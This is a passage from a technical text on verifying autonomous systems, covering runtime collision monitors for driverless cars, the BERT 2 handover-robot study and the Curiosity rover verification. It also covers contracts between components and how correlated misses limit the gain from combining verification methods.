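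The researchers compared four monitors. Two used fixed rules, one based on time to collision and the other on the RSS rules discussed earlier. The third was an autoencoder trained on moments without collisions. The fourth was a small neural network trained to predict collisions from the messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control programs. They also retrained this network after six more hours of simulation that concentrated on its mistakes. They set each monitor's threshold on separate data, aiming for false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe moments. The table shows the share of dangerous moments each monitor caught.

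| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 8.9% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 7.2% |
| Collision predictor | 48.9% | 25.0% | 64.8% | 25.2% |
| Collision predictor, retrained | 56.4% | 32.3% | 75.0% | 48.4% |

The autoencoder was almost useless on the highway. At the stricter setting, it flagged about 1.7% of safe moments and 1.5% of dangerous ones, no better than random flagging. The RSS result is consistent with the proof about following distance, because the proof assumes that the car brakes when the gap becomes too small. Here, RSS had to predict crashes while Apollo kept driving.

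Results for whole runs look better at first. In these results, a collision counts as caught if the monitor raised at least one alarm during the run. The counts below are for the collision predictor before retraining, and the last column is calculated from the published precision.

| Test and false-alarm target | Collisions caught | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
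| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

A monitor that raised an alarm in every run would catch every collision, so the detection that Cheng and colleagues describe as nearly complete at the 5% setting does not by itself show that the monitor is useful. The strict junction setting is more informative, because there the monitor caught about two-thirds of the collisions and raised an alarm in only about one safe run in eight. Even that setting's target of 1 in 100 is a thousand times the false-alarm rate in the arithmetic above. The simulated scenes were much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so they cannot show how often the monitor would stop a car on a normal journey.

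Xiong and colleagues used recordings of real traffic to test a monitor on four driving networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. The monitor used the network's internal data and compared the planned path with the predicted paths of others. With one false alarm every two minutes, it caught between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the network. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 minutes of recordings are too short to measure a practical rate such as one false alarm an hour. By the zero-failure bound, three hours without a false alarm would be just enough to support a rate that low.

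### Why monitors fail

A monitor that relies on the car's own perception may miss the same objects. In Xiong and colleagues' study, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object that the driving network had not detected. For one network, UniAD, the monitor caught 79% of collisions with detected objects but only 7 of the 40 with undetected ones, at a setting that flagged 10% of safe moments. UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages, so the monitor had little information about the rest. For two of the other networks, the monitor caught undetected objects about as often as detected ones, because traces of them remained in the networks' internal data. A monitor with its own sensor would depend less on such traces.

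Monitors can also react too late. In Cheng and colleagues' junction tests, the time-to-collision rule detected every collision at the 5% setting, but typically only 1.1 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a car 1.1 seconds from a stationary obstacle has about 15 metres left. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it still hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. The collision predictor's median warning of 2.8 seconds would leave enough room to stop. On the highway its median was 4.2 seconds, but the study classes any moment more than three seconds before a collision as safe, so some of those early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

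Sometimes no safe action remains, or the system chooses the wrong fallback. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to UniAD's brakes in a simulator that builds dangerous scenes from real recordings. After the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. Each figure is the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Other road user | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
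| Stationary | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 55.6% |

The average fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, which is good evidence that alarms can prevent crashes even when the monitor is far from perfect. Braking prevented almost all crashes with stationary obstacles, but a stopped car can still be hit by an oncoming one. Some of the remaining head-on crashes may have come from late or missing alarms, and avoiding others might have required steering. Every scene was dangerous, so the test did not measure the downsides of needless stops.

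### Choosing a safe fallback

Leahy and colleagues use the example of weaker braking to show why detecting a problem is not enough. A monitor can detect that a car no longer slows down as quickly as it should, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

At the crossing, the car needed 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road and 31 metres in rain. If rain is the only problem, slowing to about 40 km/h restores the original stopping distance. But a brake-fluid leak could produce the same measured deceleration, and the brakes may then be even weaker at the next junction. In that case, the car should stop soon, though not in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. To choose correctly, the system must identify why the braking is weaker and what surrounds the car, which requires much of the perception and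 planning that the simple backup was meant to do without.

The switching rule has to change too. In the Simplex example with ten checks a second, the decision module could wait until the obstacle was 8.4 metres away. If the maximum braking deceleration drops from 7 to 4 metres per second squared, it has to switch at 14 metres. A module that still switches at 8.4 metres hands control to the trusted controller too late to avoid a crash.

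The right fallback also depends on the machine. A drone may be able to hover or land, but hovering drains the battery and landing is dangerous over a crowd. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Leahy and colleagues call identifying and verifying the correct fallback "non-trivial". Engineers have to show that each manoeuvre is safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, including states where sensors or brakes have already failed.

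## Using several methods to check one another

Checking a car's fallback manoeuvre may require a proof of its switching rule, a simulation of the car's motion and a test of real brakes. Farrell and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine these methods. Engineers can apply several methods to the same part of a system and compare the results, which helps expose mistakes in the methods themselves. Or they can check each part with the method that suits it, then argue that the checked parts work together.

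### A robot hands over a table leg

Webster and colleagues compared three methods on BERT 2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then checks its sensors and should let go only if they detect the person's gaze on the leg, a hand on the leg and a pull against the robot's fingers.

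The researchers set targets of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. They compared the methods on the success rate because two methods can easily agree on a yes-or-no answer even when their models differ in important ways.

The researchers began with a formal model in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The person in the model always behaved correctly. They had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each was right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%, which met both targets.

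The rate was so high because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed, and the model's only way to fail was for 100 seconds to pass without agreement. As a rough illustration, one round of three readings succeeds with a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, so six rounds in a row would all fail about once in 120,000 handovers.

In early simulation runs, the researchers saw the robot drop the leg, a failure the formal model had left out. They added a check for drops and ran 100 simulated handovers, of which 80 succeeded. This fell short of the factory target, which the robot had met in the formal model.

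To find out whether the formal model or the simulator was more accurate, the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times. Its grip failed three times, so the formal model had predicted too few drops and the simulator far too many. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Of the 12 failures, two were grip failures, seven happened because the robot missed the person's pull, and three because it missed the hand. If the trials were independent, 88 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 94%. The robot therefore met the laboratory target but failed the factory one.

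The first two methods, formal modelling and simulation, could easily have given the same wrong answer. The simulator's score was low because it made the robot's grip unrealistically poor, and this error helped to expose an error in the formal model. With a realistic grip the score would have been about 97%, and both methods would have passed a robot that fails, because the simulator did not yet reproduce the sensor failures that spoiled ten of the volunteers' handovers.

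### Repairing the formal model

To correct the model, the researchers replaced the guessed sensor failure rates with those measured in handovers with the volunteers: 7.1% for the pressure sensor, 3.1% for the location sensor and 0% for the gaze sensor. PRISM still returned 99.9995%.

The new sensor failure rates were correct for a whole handover, which is what the researchers had measured, but the model applied them to each reading and then let the sensor try again. A second reading might not help, because the pressure failures happened when volunteers pulled more gently than usual, and someone who pulls too gently will probably still be doing so a moment later.

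Webster and colleagues restructured the model so that each sensor took one reading per handover and kept the result. They then added the two missing kinds of failure: grip failure and a software crash that the simulator had revealed.

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
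| Measured sensor rates, one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Grip failure added, at 2% | 88.2% |
| Software crash added, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

The crash appeared after the researchers tuned the simulator. They gave the objects and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, and made the simulated tracking system lose the leg in 3.1% of readings. By trial and error, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, until pressure failures were about as common as with the volunteers. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

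In one of those runs, the control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion-planning software in time and had no instructions for that case. The formal model had not included this failure, and nobody had seen it in the trials with volunteers. That is unsurprising, since a fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100. The crash may happen only on the computer that ran the simulation, but the researchers could not rule it out on the real robot, so they added it to the formal model as a precaution.

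### What the final agreement is worth

The three methods ended with success rates of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88%. This looks like strong confirmation, but the three figures are not independent. The formal model's result is the product of four rates:

0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.880

The first is the chance of avoiding the software crash, which came from the simulator. The other three are the chances of avoiding a grip failure, a missed pull and a missed hand, which came from the volunteer trials. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to those trials. The match therefore shows that they had identified the main causes of failure and could reproduce them, but it adds little evidence that the true rate is 88%. Webster and colleagues accept that the volunteer trials alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that the agreement makes it more trustworthy.

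A more demanding test would be to change something and predict the result. The engineers could make the pressure sensor more sensitive and calculate the new success rate in both the model and the simulator before inviting new volunteers. If the predictions were right, the engineers would have some reason to trust the model and the simulator in cases that nobody has tried.

The result also applies only to cooperative, practised people. Each volunteer trained until they had completed three handovers in a row, and the researchers told them to try to succeed. Eight of the ten had a background in robotics. The formal model also set the chance that a person loses interest to zero. A tired worker who looks away halfway through a handover might do much worse.

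Sometimes the methods will still disagree when time or money runs out. For that case, Webster and colleagues suggest using a range. If three methods give 92%, 93% and 98%, they all support the claim that the system is at least 92% reliable. This is sensible if the lowest figure is not too optimistic. With a better grip in the first simulation, the lowest figure would have been about 97%, and the claim of at least 97% reliability would have been false.

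The comparison was much better at finding faults. It exposed the missing drops, the poor simulated grip, the misapplied sensor rates and the crash. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar benefit in a project on a robot arm that grasps space debris. The engineers used proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical test rig, and found that hardware limits affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

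### One requirement, three different checks

Webster and colleagues used the same three methods to check BERT 2's requirements other than its success rate, but did not resolve the disagreements between the methods. The table shows four of these requirements, with the number of runs that met each one out of those that tested it.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
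| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| If the person is not ready, the robot keeps hold of it | 100% | 53 of 53 | No such case |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| The hand moves slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | No such case | 90 of 90 |

In the first row, the simulation seems to contradict the other two methods because the researchers had turned one English sentence into two different properties. The simulation's check counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so a run in which a sensor missed the person's pull did not count as a test. The volunteers' trials used what people could see on video, so a missed pull counted as a failure.

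The second row is weaker evidence than the first. Every volunteer was ready every time, so no physical trial tested whether the robot holds on when it should. The simulation again relied on the sensors to decide who was ready. The formal model assumed that people always behave correctly and that no sensor ever mistakes an unready person for a ready one. The researchers had set that error rate to zero because they had observed no such errors, but they could not have observed any when every volunteer was ready. If the sensors do make this mistake, the robot may drop a table leg on someone's foot, and none of the three methods would have revealed the problem.

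The speed requirements show why combining methods is still useful. PRISM could not check them, because its model contained no speeds or distances. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, but real people did. Both the simulation and the trials showed that the robot sometimes broke its speed limit while resetting, so the researchers recommended limiting its speed during the reset.

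### Contracts between components

Comparing methods in this way takes a lot of work even for a single handover. A whole vehicle also contains parts that have little in common, such as a neural network for vision, a route planner and the software that passes messages between them. It makes sense to use a different method for each, provided someone can show what the results establish together.

One way is to write a contract for each component, consisting of an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two contracts. Let A₁ and G₁ be the assumption and guarantee of the first component, and A₂ and G₂ those of the second. The sign ◇ means "eventually". The rule needs four facts:

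1. A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, so the first component keeps its contract.
2. A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂, so the second component keeps its contract.
3. The output of the first component is the input of the second.
4. G₁ ⇒ A₂, so the first guarantee is strong enough for the second assumption.

It follows that A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂. If the first component receives suitable input, the second eventually delivers its guarantee.

Their example is a rover that inspects targets on a grid. A detection component reports obstacles, a planner produces routes that avoid them, and a decision program picks the shortest route. The researchers proved the planner's contract with a theorem prover and checked the decision program with tools for that kind of software. They proposed testing the detection component, because it may contain a learned part that nobody can verify formally. Applying the rule twice gives the conclusion that, if the detection component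 receives valid input, the rover will eventually choose the shortest safe route.

Proving the fourth fact can catch mistakes that checking each component separately would miss. Suppose the detection team guarantees that every obstacle it reports is real, while the planner needs every real obstacle to be reported. Both components could pass all their own checks, and the rover could still drive into a rock that detection had missed. Anyone who tried to prove G₁ ⇒ A₂ would find that the planner's assumption does not follow from the detection team's guarantee.

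For the car at the crossing, the vision component might guarantee to detect any pedestrian from at least 25 metres away in daylight. The braking component might assume detection at 25 metres and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and guarantee to stop ten feet short of the pedestrian. These contracts are compatible on a dry road. In rain, the car needs 31 metres to stop, so the braking team has to change its assumption, and the engineers can see at once that the vision guarantee is no longer enough.

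Burgio and colleagues recommend contracts for cars partly because competing companies supply the components and may refuse to reveal how they work. A carmaker can combine the contracts without seeing inside the components. But conclusions drawn from the combined contracts hold only if each component satisfies its own contract, and the carmaker may have no way to prove that. Burgio and colleagues therefore propose monitors that check the contracts' assumptions and guarantees while the car drives. Ordinary monitors work better for components with clear outputs than for learned components, whose outputs come with varying confidence.

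The rule has two further limits. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the rule would permit a brake command that arrives after the collision. A car needs contracts that specify times. The rule also describes a line of components, whereas a vehicle's components form a loop, in which braking changes what the camera sees next. Suppose the vision contract assumes a speed below 50 km/h, and the speed controller's contract assumes that vision reads the speed-limit signs correctly. Each contract depends on the other, so neither can be proved first. Engineers can solve this by proving that both contracts hold at the start, and that if both hold at one moment, both hold at the next. This is the same reasoning as a loop invariant, and it needs more than the four facts above.

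### Four tools for a Mars rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) tried a different verification tool for each part of a larger system. A team on Earth makes most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and messages take 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. The researchers extended a public simulation of the rover with a program that makes decisions on board. The simulated rover patrols between waypoints A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

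The simulation uses the Robot Operating System, or ROS, a common framework in which separate programs exchange messages.

| Part of the system | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| The decision program | AJPF, a model checker for this kind of program | After a command to go to A, the rover eventually believes that it is at A |
| The response to sensor data | Dafny, a program prover | The rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready |
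| Messages to and from the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command eventually receives a result |
| Sensor readings during a run | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | Wind and radiation below 5 on the model's scales count as "fine" |

Each tool did something the others could not easily do. AJPF can check claims about the decision program's beliefs and actions but cannot handle the message passing. Proving properties of the ROS code, which is in C++ and Python, was not feasible, so the monitors checked it as it ran. The researchers took the rules the monitors check from their formal models. For example, one Dafny proof relies on a classification of wind and radiation readings, and a monitor checks that the messages in the running system follow the same classification.

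These monitors are the main link between the results. The study did not use contracts to join the four parts and left a common framework for later work. Some failures could therefore go undetected. Suppose the rover estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned, and the wheels slip in sand. The wheel software finishes its task and sends a result, so the FDR4 property holds. The decision program then records a belief that the rover has reached A, so the AJPF property holds too. But the rover is somewhere else, perhaps still in an area of high radiation.

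A contract would have made this gap easier to see. The decision program would need an assumption such as "the reported position is within one metre of the true one", and someone would have to find a component that guarantees it, which no component in the study did.

AJPF checked the actual decision program, while Dafny checked a separate model of how the rover decides, and the study contains no proof that the two always choose the same action. The monitor reads only messages, so a faulty radiation sensor that always reports 2 would satisfy its rule. The researchers also assumed a sufficient battery and a map known in advance, and they ran everything in a simulator.

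### From the rover study to working contracts

Many of the same researchers have since built the missing framework. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) write a contract for each important program in a ROS system and derive properties of the whole system from these contracts. Their main example is a rover that inspects a nuclear store. The VANDA tool automatically turns the contracts into runtime monitors. If an engineer misreads a contract and proves the wrong thing about a component, the monitor may still catch the violation, because VANDA generates it directly from the contract.

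The framework leaves several steps to people. Engineers first simplify the network of programs by hand, and may merge some programs and drop others. If they drop a faulty program, it will have no contract. They must also check that the contracts reflect what the rover's users need. Luckcuck and colleagues do not formally link the contracts to every verification tool, so someone has to translate each contract into a formula or a set of tests.

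Translation can change what the result is about. In an earlier project on an inspection rover, some of the same researchers could not verify the planner on grids larger than 4 by 4 with their first method. They switched to a proof that covers grids of any size, but it applied to a more abstract planner than the one in their original model. The proof covered more grids but may have represented the planner less accurately.

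### Joint confidence

Neither way of combining methods settles whether different techniques verify the same property, a question Farrell and colleagues raise. BERT 2's requirement about a person who is ready shows how easily the properties can differ, even when one team writes all the checks. A practical precaution is to run every version of a requirement on the same recorded events. If the engineers had replayed a handover in which the robot missed a pull, the simulation's check would have ignored it and the video check would have failed it. The engineers would then have noticed the difference before comparing any totals.

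They also ask whether engineers can express their overall confidence as a number. There is no obvious way to combine the results of proofs, tests and monitors. For their grid rover, Cardoso and colleagues proposed simply counting how many kinds of method have examined each component. They planned testing, simulation and formal methods for the planner and the decision program, but only testing for detection. The count helps engineers decide where to work next, in this case on detection, because the safety of every route depends on it. But the count is a poor measure of confidence. BERT 2's requirement to keep hold of the object had passed two kinds of check, but both relied on the assumption that the sensors correctly reported whether the person was ready.

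Even when every component has a measured accuracy, combining the figures takes care, and Burgio and colleagues list this among the open challenges for driverless cars. Suppose a driver-monitoring system uses one program to find the driver's face and another to judge from the face whether the driver is drowsy. If the first is right 98% of the time and the second 95%, multiplying the figures to get 93% for the whole system is correct only if the 95% was measured on faces that the first program had found. If the test images had neatly marked faces, the second program may do worse on the tilted, half-lit ones it receives in the car.

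The roadmap in the 2026 workshop report places templates for presenting evidence within the next ten years. It places contract languages that can express the uncertainties of autonomous systems, and tools that can exchange results, ten to twenty years away. Until then, developers who need one overall judgement for a safety case have to write much of the argument that connects the evidence themselves.

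## How much safety a second or third method adds

A second method adds safety only if it catches faults that the first one misses. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard, but an accident can happen when holes in many slices briefly line up.

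If three methods each miss 10% of dangerous faults and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But Reason also observed that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, and that conditions such as time pressure and understaffing can weaken defences long before an accident. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from a US health agency, gives an example from surgery. Hospitals try to prevent operations on the wrong side of the body by labelling X-rays, having the surgeon mark the spot when first meeting the patient, and checking the mark against the records. In an emergency, a hurried technologist may mislabel the X-ray and the surgeon may first meet the patient unconscious in the operating room, so the emergency defeats all three checks. A release deadline could similarly undermine a car's proofs, simulations and track tests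 by cutting them all short.

### The covariance of two methods

Let a(i) be the chance that method A misses a particular fault i, and b(i) the chance that method B misses it. Suppose that different people apply the two methods without comparing notes, so for any given fault, A's result has no influence on B's. The chance that both miss fault i is then a(i) × b(i). For a fault picked at random, it is the average of this product over all faults, written E[ab], and

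E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first term on the right is the product of the two average miss rates, which would be the whole answer if the misses were independent. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average of (a(i) − E[a]) × (b(i) − E[b]). It is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In that case, A's missing a fault is evidence that the fault is hard, so B is more likely to miss it too.

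Suppose 90% of faults are ordinary and 10% are hard. Methods A and B have the same weaknesses, and method C has different ones.

| | Ordinary faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| B misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| C misses | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| A and B both miss | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |
| A and C both miss | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

If the methods missed faults independently, either pair would let through 1% of faults. The covariance adds 2.25 percentage points for A and B and subtracts 0.45 for A and C. All three methods look equally good on their own, but A and B together let through almost six times as many faults as A and C.

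A third method of the same kind helps even less. Of the faults that escape both A and B, 93% are hard, so another method like them misses about 52% of the remaining faults and reduces the share of all faults that go undetected only from 3.25% to 1.7%. If C is the third method instead, that share falls to 0.055%.

This result came from research on software that runs several versions of a program at once. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models versions that different people write separately from one specification. The share of programmers whose version fails can vary from input to input. When two versions come from the same population of programmers, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of that share, which can't be negative. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. *Conceptual modeling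 of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different development methods and shows that their versions could, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions would.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. They also showed that the formula works for reliability if each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure. The weighting matters because a method can find many faults that rarely cause failures.

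They illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others by running tests. The figures for pairs were calculated by multiplying the miss rates for each fault separately.

| Share of faults missed | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
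| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| A reader and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| A reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, readers missed one fault 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. For another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%. Eight faults are too few to establish that the covariance was really negative, since a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. The advantage of a mixed pair is more convincing, because it appeared in both programs.

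### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers had hoped that the versions would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

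Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 shared failures.

Some of the shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one programmer remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults they examined.

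Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment, calling the student programmers' working methods casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small. They also pointed to their own study of six flight-control programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that the flight-control study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This is one side's account, but a NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from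 another project and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. That result is better evidence than either side's arguments about method.

Mark Joseph raised a stronger objection. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when its programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, similar or not. The two replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft that cannot fly without the answer, but some systems can stop safely instead. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. For a car, the objection is stronger the safer its fallback manoeuvre is.

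Extra versions did reduce failures in the experiment, but by less than independence would predict. A single program failed on about 700 of every million inputs on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

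*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The study used 23 language models, five agent programs and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

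Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one version to 131 for three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single version. The benefit therefore depended heavily on which three versions were combined, and a buyer could not easily recognise a bad group beforehand.

### Shared errors in networks and sensors

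Cars often combine several neural networks or sensors in the hope that one will notice what another misses. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often image classifiers make mistakes on the same images. They varied the networks' training data, design and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together.

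If two networks are each wrong on 1% of images and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.60% of images, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. So the second network catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes. The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but each network became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a rough imitation of different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but still left it too high. The experiments used small academic image sets, so the correlation of 0.6 does not apply to a car's camera and radar.

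*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate language models, and models from the same developer, are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If a team uses one model to write a car's software and another to write the tests, the tests may therefore be a weaker check than the team expects.

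Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail independently, since low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises designs that merge camera, radar and lidar into one channel, because a car built to rely on all three may cope badly when one fails. It favours separate subsystems, such as one that could drive with radar and lidar alone.

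But some faults affect every sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in sensors that observe a car's surroundings, points to software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it. For example, if a shared program delivers all readings two-tenths of a second late, a car approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h will be 2.8 metres closer than every sensor indicates. The readings will match, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Calibration faults are another problem, because they shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work.

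### Common blind spots

A common blind spot is a kind of fault that several methods tend to miss together, usually because of something they share. The table gives examples for the car at the crossing.

| What the methods share | How they could all miss the same fault |
|---|---|
| Requirements document | It never mentions wheelchairs, so the proof, the simulation and the track test all pass a car that ignores wheelchair users |
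| Scenario catalogue | Every pedestrian in it walks, so neither the simulator nor the test track includes a child who runs |
| Training set | The pedestrian detector and the generator of simulated images both learned from daytime footage, so neither represents night scenes well |
| Team | The engineers believe that the car behind always keeps its distance, and build this belief into the model, the simulator and the pass criteria |

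A monitor that uses the main system's camera has the same weakness. So did the two checks of the handover robot that relied on its sensors to show who was ready. Redundant mechanical parts can fail together too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Separate teams help less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that test designers overlook the same cases as programmers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 missile programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures. Engineers probably gain more by changing what a method depends on, for example by taking half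 the test scenarios from crash records instead of the team's own catalogue.

### Why engineers can rarely measure the covariance

To calculate the covariance, engineers need to know how often each method misses each fault. The railway psychologists could estimate this because dozens of people searched for the same planted faults. A real project usually applies each method once, so for each fault it learns only whether the method found it. Littlewood and colleagues note that data from a few real programs will probably contain each fault only once. Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The researchers based the railway faults on ones they had seen during fieldwork, so the experiment would never have included a fault that everyone overlooks.

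The overlap between two methods' findings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults, and the engineers apply methods A and B from the first example. On average, both methods find 832.5 of the faults, each finds another 67.5 that the other misses, and 32.5 escape both. The engineers can't see the last group. If they assume independence, they estimate it as

67.5 × 67.5 / 832.5 = 5.5

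The true number is six times as large. Both methods missed most of the hard faults that would have revealed the covariance.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating miss rates for classes of faults, which recur from one program to the next. In the railway data, faults involving the routes of trains were harder for readers, and other faults were harder for testers. Using only the average miss rates for these two classes, the researchers estimated that a reader and a tester would together miss 18.8% of the 16 faults, close to the 18.9% they calculated from the individual faults. This could help with familiar kinds of fault, but researchers can't estimate a miss rate for a class that nobody has thought of.

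When failures are very rare, measuring how often two systems fail together takes as much evidence as testing the combination. Suppose a developer wants at most one dangerous perception failure per 100 million miles. As Gottschalk and colleagues explain, using two independent subsystems would greatly reduce the testing needed. Each could fail once in 10,000 miles, a rate that about 37,000 failure-free miles per subsystem would support. But a correlation of only 0.0001 between their failures would double the rate at which both fail. Showing that the joint rate is no more than twice the target would still take about 150 million miles without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates.

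If two methods each miss 10% of faults, together they could miss anywhere from none to 10%, and we can't narrow that range without a defensible estimate of the covariance between their misses. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

Engineers can still use the model to decide how to divide their effort between methods. The square of a(i) − b(i) is never negative, so for every fault a(i) × b(i) is at most the average of a(i)² and b(i)². Applying A and B once each therefore leaves, on average, no more faults than the midpoint between applying A twice and applying B twice. If two rounds of simulation and two rounds of track testing would leave the same number of faults, one round of each will do at least as well as either, and better unless both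 methods have exactly the same weaknesses.

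## Safety cases and the rules for approval

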